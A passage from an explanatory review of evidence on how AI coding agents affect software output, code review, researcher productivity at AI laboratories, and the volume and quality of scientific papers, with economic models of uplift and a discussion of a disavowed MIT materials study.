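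The two studies are therefore compatible. He and colleagues counted pull requests, an intermediate step in producing software, and a company can double its pull requests while its finished products increase much less. The studies also cover different populations. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time programmer. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like the company's staff.

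Releases also measure output imperfectly. A project that publishes an update every month may keep that schedule while putting twice as many improvements into each update, and the table implies that the average release now contains nearly twice as many pull requests. A company that runs an online service may update it continuously without publishing numbered releases. The 30% could therefore understate the growth in useful software, and the 180% probably overstates it.

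### Measures of quality

The share of changes later undone, or reverted, is easy to collect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this share fell slightly even as AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide not to patch it. The share can also fall while the number of failures grows. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8, so users and colleagues had more reverts to deal with.

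Counting bugs would measure quality more directly, but the researchers had no bug records. They found that pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6 times, more than those that add features. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced. Even with complete records, the number of known bugs would depend on how hard people look for them. A company that starts using AI to search for bugs will find more even if its code is no worse.

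Another sign of poor quality is code that developers soon have to rework. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is a coarse test, because the fix may concern a different part of the code. He and colleagues also cite research by Popescu and colleagues, who found that developers rewrite or replace agent-written code more often than other code. Rework used to be a sign of wasted labor, but it matters less if an agent can do it cheaply. A lack of rework is also hard to interpret, because code may go untouched either because it is excellent or because it has been abandoned.

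The evidence on whether AI makes code harder to maintain is mixed. Among the studies that He and colleagues review, one found that open-source projects became more complex after adopting the AI code editor Cursor, and another found that AI adds "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. But in an experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Complexity scores only approximate how much work future maintainers will face, and an experiment is too short to show what happens after years of changes that no person fully understands. It is also unclear how readable code needs to be for people if agents will do most of the maintenance.

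Reviewers can judge some of this before code is merged. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) tested how often reviewers agree with the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an AI system a real bug report and runs tests on its fix. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so their decisions were far from consistent. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

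The AI systems had one attempt each, whereas people usually revise their code after feedback. The newest system was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do much better. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because of growing contamination, which occurs when models have seen the problems or answers in training. OpenAI also notes that automatic tests written for one particular fix may reject other valid ones, although METR found this problem in only one of the 27 bug reports it checked.

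Maintainers may accept a fix that is of little use to anyone, and acceptance rates are hard to compare over time if reviewers become less careful. How much people use software is a closer measure of its value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and neither did downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

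The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them. Download counts also exclude software that companies write for themselves, including nearly all the code that AI laboratories use for research. A program that helps one laboratory train a better model may be very valuable even if it has only a dozen users.

### Review as a cost

Counts of merged code measure the author's output but leave out the reviewer's time. Suppose a pull request takes four hours to write and one to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour. The author can now write four times as many in the same time, but each one takes two hours of people's time instead of five, so productivity rises by a factor of only 2.5. The team also needs four times as many hours of review, or has to review less carefully.

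The company He and colleagues studied mostly reviewed less. Its pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. The company's target measure did not include any of these changes in review.

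Open-source AI research shows a similar decline, but mainly among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

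AI can also help review code, but its comments need checking too. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether comments from AI reviewers were valid. Reviewing AI output takes time outside coding too. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

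Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck as it merged more code. Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had already missed those bugs, so the test shows what an AI reviewer can add to human review, but not how many bugs would get through if it replaced people.

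## From more code to more research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. The gain depends on how much of the job was coding before AI, and on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a fixed job. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and 20 on other work. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the code takes 2.5 hours and the whole week's work takes 22.5, a gain of 1.78 times. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the gain could never exceed 2. When a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the overall gain is:

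1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

Anthropic cites the law to explain its bottleneck in code review, and says its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Amdahl's law holds the mix of work fixed, so it gives old-task uplift. It also starts from coding speed, while Anthropic's eightfold figure is for total output. An engineer could produce eight times as much code by coding eight times as fast for the same hours, or four times as fast for twice the hours. To get from total output to value, we need a formula that lets people change how they spend their time.

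### Kwa's estimate

Economists use production functions for this. A production function is a formula that gives total output from the quantity of each input. In July 2026 Kwa treated research as the output, with code and all other work as the inputs, and began with the most common production function, called Cobb-Douglas:

research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer among people he asked. This gives the same square-root formula as METR's example of the engineer. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

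Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. Kwa also tried other values with a more general formula:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is researcher uplift and g is the factor by which AI raises the code written per hour. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes U = g^β.) A further equation connects both to M, the factor by which total code output rose:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

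Neither g nor σ is public for Anthropic, but M is 8. For any assumed elasticity, the two equations then give the coding speedup and the uplift. These are Kwa's results when coding took half of researchers' time before AI:

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
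| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their old coding time for other things. If extra code is a good substitute, they would move most of their week into coding, and a much smaller speedup would produce the same amount of code.

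The effects nearly cancel only when M is near 8. Kwa shows that for elasticities close to 1, the change in the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If code output had risen 100-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from about 4 to 26.

Kwa therefore prefers data on total code output to data on coding speed. If we knew only that researchers coded eight times as fast, the same elasticities would imply an uplift between 2.2 and 4.5. Total output narrows the range because it also reflects how much time people choose to spend coding.

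### The cap under perfect complements

At an elasticity of zero, code and other work are perfect complements, like left and right shoes. A researcher who no longer needed any time to write code could spend all 40 hours on other work instead of 20. That would double both the other work and the amount of useful code, so M could never exceed 2.

Because M was 8, Kwa rules out perfect complements. He also thinks researchers at Anthropic code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. Records of how staff spend their time would help settle this. If staff still spend about half their time coding, the elasticity is near 1.

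This reasoning assumes that people wrote the extra code because their research needed it. Someone confident that code and other work are strong complements could instead conclude that most of the new code is surplus. Both views are consistent with the eightfold rise, so the estimate depends on what the code is worth.

### Longer code for the same job

To estimate how much longer AI makes code, Kwa used data from METR's first trial on the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI. He estimated that their pull requests were 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.57, and he calls this estimate "sketchy". Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of 2.1 under Cobb-Douglas. Using 1.22 instead gives an uplift of 2.6, and using 2.57 gives 1.8.

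Becker and colleagues had made a similar comparison that also adjusted for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. They found 47% more lines of code per expected hour with AI, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six if AI had no effect. Using their figure instead gives an uplift of 2.3. They warn that some files in the data were generated automatically, which makes line counts noisier.

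The correction could be too large or too small for Anthropic. It treats all the extra length as worthless, although some of it may have been useful tests or documentation, and it is based on models from early 2025. Kwa doubts that longer code could account for much more than a factor of two, because of when the growth happened. In the last quarter of 2025, AI probably already wrote most of the code, and code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It reached 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Unless newer models write much longer code for the same work than older ones did, most of the later growth is not padding. But Kwa concedes that code could become bloated if researchers write it so fast that they stop reading it.

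Data from elsewhere conflict on whether individual code changes have grown. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers 33,228 pull requests to vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. The number of merged pull requests grew about 21-fold in one and 18-fold in the other, but the median number of lines added changed little, from 18 to 19 in vLLM and from 26 to 22 in SGLang. At Meta, by contrast, the amount of code in each change more than doubled. Neither result measures padding directly, since a pull request can stay short while doing less, or grow because it does more.

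A direct test would be to take samples of code written by people and by AI, remove every unnecessary line, and compare how much each sample shrinks.

### Low-stakes code

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a single chart, more than code that could ruin an expensive training run. Kwa models this by treating low-stakes and high-stakes code as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

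Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines in total, they must now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. They would shift time toward high-stakes code and end up with about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. The total output is worth about 6.2 times as much as before, so researcher uplift is 2.5 instead of 2.8.

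Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took from 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, which gives uplifts from 2.7 down to 2.3. Also correcting for longer code lowers the range to between 1.8 and 2.1.

A more extreme split would lower the uplift further. Suppose low-stakes code took a quarter of coding time, AI made it 29 times as fast, and AI helped with nothing else. If researchers kept the same hours, they would produce eight times as many lines, but their uplift would be only 1.5. Kwa finds this implausible because people now write very little code by hand, so AI must be speeding up the important code as well. But using AI doesn't prove that it speeds people up, since most developers in METR's first trial kept using an AI tool that had probably slowed them down. Kwa also cites the gains of around 2x that people reported in METR's survey and the developers who refused to work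 without AI, but both reflect what people believe about their own speed.

### Barely useful code and wasted time

Researchers also write barely useful code for Cadillac tasks, such as charting how a project's parts depend on one another. The production function already partly accounts for this, because each additional line adds less value than the one before. Subtracting all such code would therefore count the same problem twice. A further correction makes sense only if people write more of it than the production function predicts.

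That could happen if they spend their time badly. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and a researcher who enjoys coding goes from 20 hours of it a week to 32. Code output rises eightfold, but the time left for everything else falls from 20 hours to eight. With Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.8. Keeping the old hours would have given five times as much code and an uplift of 2.2. The formula that starts from the eightfold rise in code and assumes no loss of other work gives 2.8.

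Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI improves. AI-written code may stay padded by a roughly constant factor, but people are more tempted to write too much code as coding gets faster and more fun.

### Disagreement within METR

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. If AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

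Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's first trial, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as a person's and about half of it might have very little value. Adjusting for both would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of 1.6.

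Rush also thinks Kwa gives too little weight to whose code Anthropic counts. The average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months, including people who build products instead of doing research. If most of the growth came from product teams, research would have gained less. The average could also rise without anyone working faster if occasional contributors stopped coding and dropped out of the count.

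The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time matters even more than the elasticity. Kwa keeps it fixed for simplicity, but we can vary it using the Cobb-Douglas formula:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if code rose 8x | Uplift if code rose 4.4x (Kwa's length correction) | Uplift if code rose 2.5x (Rush's suggestion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
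| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

For a researcher's output to double, coding must have taken up a third of the job if all the new code counts, 47% of it after Kwa's length correction, and 76% with Rush's figure. Kwa's result is therefore robust to the elasticity but sensitive to the coding share and the quality of the code. An eightfold rise in code is compatible with an uplift of 1.5 or 3.

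Ryan Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, was about 1.55, near the bottom of that range. Greenblatt had little confidence in the guess, and Anthropic's code output has grown since then, so the guess doesn't directly contradict Kwa's figure.

### From researchers to a research program

A research program may speed up less than its researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt suggests another Cobb-Douglas formula for AI research:

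R&D acceleration = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 gives an R&D acceleration of 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers two other pairs somewhat plausible, which lead to quite different answers:

| Exponents for labor and computing power | Acceleration from an uplift of 2 | Acceleration from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
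|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 10 |

The uplift in this formula means that every researcher works faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this serial labor acceleration and considers it much more useful than hiring proportionally more people of the same ability. If AI agents act more like extra staff than like faster researchers, putting their effect into the formula unchanged gives too high an answer.

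AI progress also speeds up less than research does. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which researchers don't speed up by working faster. The overall pace of progress is then 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times the old pace, and doubling it would take an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. By November the company expected it might soon reach that level, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

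In practice, laboratories keep adding computing power. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which would speed up research by a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.6, even if the researchers worked no faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration once this growth is included. But Tadepalli also expects a company with faster researchers to buy more computing power. If AI is the reason for the purchase, it isn't obvious whether to credit the resulting progress to computing power or to AI.

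### Jones's model and the value of progress

Jones's formula for the effect of better machines has the same form as Kwa's, but uses the machines' share of research spending instead of coding's share of researchers' time.

Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and their median result corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, the lowest value that Kwa considers plausible. They compared teams made up of different people, so the figure may not apply to code or computing power. Jones thinks everyday experience also suggests a low value. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

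This makes little difference to Kwa's step from code to researchers, but it makes a large one to Greenblatt's step from researchers to research. If we keep Greenblatt's weights and lower the elasticity from 1 to 0.5, R&D acceleration with fixed computing power becomes:

1 / (0.55/2.83 + 0.45) ≈ 1.55

This is the same calculation as Amdahl's law. Doubling the pace of research would now take an 11-fold uplift instead of a 3.5-fold one. However, Greenblatt thinks the true relationship is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases below about 30-fold.

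With an elasticity of 0.5, Jones finds that even perfect tools have limited effects. Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending in rich countries. If they all became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of that non-labor work, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast, and AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a building.

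AI can speed up research much more by taking over work that people do now. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of human research tasks, on top of everything machines already do, progress would be up to four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would be up to 225 times as fast. Jones therefore considers the share of tasks that AI can do more important than how well it does them. That share varies between fields, so AI's effect on progress does too. Nearly all of pure mathematics is thinking, while drug development and particle physics require experiments that AI can't do on its own.

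Because Jones measures progress per dollar, a laboratory must also count what it pays for AI. Suppose a researcher costs $400,000 a year and uses $200,000 of AI. If the AI multiplies the researcher's output per hour by 2.5, output per dollar rises only 1.67 times, before counting the cost of running experiments. In Jones's model, laboratories give a task to a machine only if it gets more done per dollar than a person would.

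The rate of return also depends on what the progress is worth. Suppose a medical program spends $100 million a year and its discoveries add 1,000 years of healthy life, worth $150,000 each. The program returns $1.50 for every dollar spent. If AI made progress 1.44 times as fast for the same budget, the return would rise to $2.16. Code that did nothing for patients' health would not raise this figure, so there would be no need to correct for padding or low-stakes work.

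The gain may not last. For economic growth and computer chips, where each further percentage gain takes more research, Jones expects a sudden improvement in AI to raise the growth rate more at first than later.

The method also requires an outcome that people can measure and agree on. Medicine has such an outcome in years of healthy life, but an AI laboratory could use benchmark scores, revenue or the usefulness of its next model. The same research could look like a good investment by one of these measures and a poor one by another.

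## Counts of papers and patents and the quality of science

Few sciences have an outcome as clear as years of healthy life, so studies of AI's effect on science usually count papers. Public archives hold millions of papers but seldom record who used AI to write them. Most researchers infer AI use from the text, which creates problems in addition to the difficulty of judging the papers' quality.

### Language models and the number of papers

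*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its wording with that of the originals. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted. They compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among similar authors who had no such papers.

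Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were largest among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. Depending on the archive, output rose by between 43% and 89% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and by between 24% and 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption this way produces an apparent rise in output even if AI has no effect. The month before an author's first flagged paper contains no flagged papers by definition, so the author tends to have posted fewer papers than usual that month. Later months are compared with this low baseline. Suppose the detector flags each paper with a probability of 30%, and authors' output varies randomly around a steady average.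 Output in the baseline month is then 30% below normal on average, so later months look 43% higher even though average output hasn't changed.

They also repeated the analysis with meaningless flags. Their own version of the detector gave a rise of about 43%, compared with about 35% when they flagged papers at random and about 45% when they flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word such as "data".

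Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the artifact is real but explains only part of the rise. When they made random flags as frequent as the detector's, the detector's estimate was still about 13% higher. They also used authors' 2023 papers to identify adopters, then compared the adopters' output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024, which keeps the quiet month out of the baseline. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on years before ChatGPT showed no rise. This comparison has no control group, so its estimates include the effects of anything else that raised output over those two years. A comparison with a control group, made up partly of authors who adopted AI later, gave about 7%, which they consider a lower bound.

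These estimates are well below the original ones, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the increase. Authors may turn to AI because they already have more papers to write. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another estimate, 15% for 2023 and 36% for 2024, which has the same weakness.

### The surge in preprints since late 2025

Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, counts all arXiv submissions instead of relying on detectors. Submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to November 2025, close to the archive's historical rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on the total over that period. From December 2025 to September 2026, these submissions averaged 17% above trend. Mathematics was 27% above trend, and its monthly submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

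The surge came a few months after the release of models that can work alone for long periods, and it was larger in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. Growth sped up in theoretical particle physics but slowed in experimental particle physics, although the two share conferences and funding. This fits what scientists told Codreanu and colleagues about physical experiments becoming the bottleneck. But it doesn't match a survey in which mathematicians were the least likely to use coding agents.

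About two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers came from more people posting, and the rest from more papers per author and smaller teams. The number of single-author papers rose by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology it rose by 44% even though the field's total output fell. If one person now finishes a paper that used to take three, output per researcher has risen more than the number of papers has. Contaldi can't tell whether established researchers are now doing work they would once have given to students.

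Contaldi's own paper is an example of how little work some papers now take. An agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 messages from Contaldi, who estimates that the job would otherwise have taken at least a working week. But Contaldi describes the work as an experiment in using agents, so perhaps nobody would have written the paper by hand.

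The count can't show which papers used AI or whether they are any good. Another change that affected mathematics and theory in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern, although Contaldi knows of no such change.

### Citations and the range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted a much larger study, since published in Nature, of AI as a research method rather than a writing aid. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model, BERT, to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI in the research. Its classifications agreed well with experts' labels, and it identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates ChatGPT, so the results mainly describe older methods such as image-recognition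 networks.

Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. These ratios don't measure how much AI helps a given scientist, because a researcher counts as a user after publishing a paper that used AI, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. Suppose half of all researchers write one paper and half write nine, and every paper has the same tiny chance of using AI. AI users would then average 8.2 papers and everyone else about five, even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage among scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

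AI papers also received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. Citations partly measure how many people work on a topic, and AI has been a crowded one. They also become less informative as papers become easier to write. If scientists write twice as many papers with reference lists of the same length, earlier work will receive twice as many citations without having become any more useful. The same problem would affect citation-weighted patent counts if AI helped firms file more patents.

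Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. The main reason seems to be that AI needs data, so researchers use it where data are plentiful.

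The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean science as a whole has become narrower by that much. Overall coverage would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from other topics. That may be happening, but AI papers were less than 1% of the total.

### Novelty, acceptance and replication

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about individual papers. They used keywords and a language model to identify AI papers, and compared them with a random sample of other papers from every field. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and widely cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, a large difference when the average chance is about 10%.

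Ding and colleagues measured novelty by unusual combinations of existing knowledge and by new phrases. Papers that applied existing AI models did best on combinations, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did better on new phrases. A chemist who applies a standard AI model may score well on combinations partly because few earlier chemistry papers drew on AI research. If many chemists do the same, each paper can look novel while the field becomes more uniform, so these results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues.

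A related measure, the disruption score, is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier research it built on. AI can distort scores that rely on reference lists because it changes what people cite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI adopters were 12% more likely to cite books and cited slightly newer and less famous work. A paper's score could therefore change even if the research behind it didn't. AI also changes authors' vocabulary, which can distort scores based on new phrases.

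Acceptance by a journal depends on both experts' judgment and competition for space. If a journal publishes a fixed number of papers, its acceptance rate falls as submissions rise, whatever their quality. Expert ratings avoid this problem, but experts increasingly use AI to write their reviews, and spotting errors from the text alone is hard. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) describes a test at a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

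Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study to see whether they get the same result, is harder to influence with good writing. It is also slow and expensive, and none of these large studies used it. AI may make it much cheaper to rerun an analysis of existing data, but not to repeat a laboratory experiment.

### Polished prose as a signal

Careful writing used to take effort, so editors could treat it as a rough sign that the research was careful too. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still holds by scoring abstracts with a standard formula that rates text as more complex if it has longer words and sentences. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers with no sign of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.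 AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) quotes Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, as saying that a language model can make weaker science "look really good".

This reversal doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The most complex AI-assisted abstracts may come from authors who left most of the writing to the model and who may also have taken less care with the research. Evidence on average quality is mixed. *More Versus Better, Part III*, published in the management journal *Organization Science*, reports that the journal's editors reject most AI-written submissions without sending them for review. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) covers 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of poor scholarship. Both can be true, since journals had already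 filtered out the weakest manuscripts before those articles appeared.

The old signal, writing quality, was also unfair to good scientists who write poorly in English. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analyzed 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The change was greatest among authors working where English is not the native language. These authors gain if reviewers stop judging them on their English, but Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead.

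Reviewers could also keep rewarding polished presentation after it has become easy to produce. *Certification under Cheap Generation* models a journal whose reviewers value both presentation and substance. The journal improves science on balance only if its reward for presentation relative to substance stays below a threshold, which depends on how hard each is to produce.

### More projects, less thoroughly done

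AI could lower the quality of papers even if it never made a mistake. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) show this in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, using a model adapted from a biological one of how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on. In their model, a researcher spends a fixed time on discovery, learns how valuable the project could be, and then either drops it or develops it. Developing it requires some basic work, such as making figures and formatting. The researcher can then spend more time on optional improvements, such as follow-up experiments or checks of the statistics, each of which adds less than the one before.

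The researcher stops improving a paper when another week on it would add less value than a typical week spent on the whole cycle of finding and developing projects. If AI speeds up discovery or required work, that typical week becomes more valuable, so the researcher moves on sooner and papers become less thorough. If AI speeds up optional improvements, each week spent on them achieves more, so papers become more thorough. The overall effect on thoroughness depends on where AI saves the most time.

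A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all projects are equally promising, discovery and required work together take 16 weeks, and a paper with b weeks of optional work is worth b/(b + 4). Someone who works 48 weeks a year and wants to produce the most value would then do the following:

| What AI makes four times as fast | Papers per year | Value of each paper | Value per year |
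|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Discovery and required work | 6 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Optional improvements | 2.4 | 0.80 | 1.92 |
| Everything | 8 | 0.67 | 5.33 |

When AI speeds up only discovery and required work, the number of papers triples and each one is worth 25% less, but the year's work is still worth more than twice as much. Quality falls because AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and it doesn't change when AI speeds up everything equally. It would rise if AI became especially good at checking results and ruling out other explanations.

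Real projects differ in promise, which affects what gets published. Faster discovery makes researchers choosier, because starting again takes less time. The average paper could then be better even though each project gets less work. Faster required work makes researchers less choosy, so they publish weaker projects they would once have dropped.

Duede and colleagues hold institutions fixed and assume that researchers' rewards match the value of their papers. If journals responded by requiring more work for every paper, researchers would, by the same logic, do fewer projects more thoroughly. So far, little direct evidence supports the model. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, those with free access to a coding agent started more projects, but the quality of their papers, as graded by an AI, did not drop.

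### A disavowed study of materials research

For a few months, the best evidence on AI and discovery seemed to be a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted in November 2024, described an AI tool for designing materials at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

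The paper also claimed that the best scientists had nearly doubled their output because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were promising, while the bottom third gained little and wasted time testing bad ones. It appeared to follow AI's effect from ideas to products, which few studies can do.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). It had conducted a confidential review after receiving allegations about the paper, and it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both thanked in a footnote to the paper, had reported their own concerns to MIT and said that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT cited student privacy and did not say what was wrong with the data.

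None of the paper's numbers should count as evidence, including those about judgment. The claim that skilled scientists gain more from AI may still be true, but it needs support from other studies. The case also shows that plausibility is a poor guide to whether a result is reliable. The paper was widely discussed before any journal had accepted it, and its detailed figures on patents and products made it persuasive.

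### Who pays for the extra papers

Authors receive most of the benefit of an extra paper, while editors, reviewers and readers bear much of the burden. In the numerical example, speeding up discovery and required work raised the value of a year's research from 1.33 to 3.00. If each paper took reviewing and reading time worth 0.42 from other people, the net value would be 0.5 both before and after the speedup.

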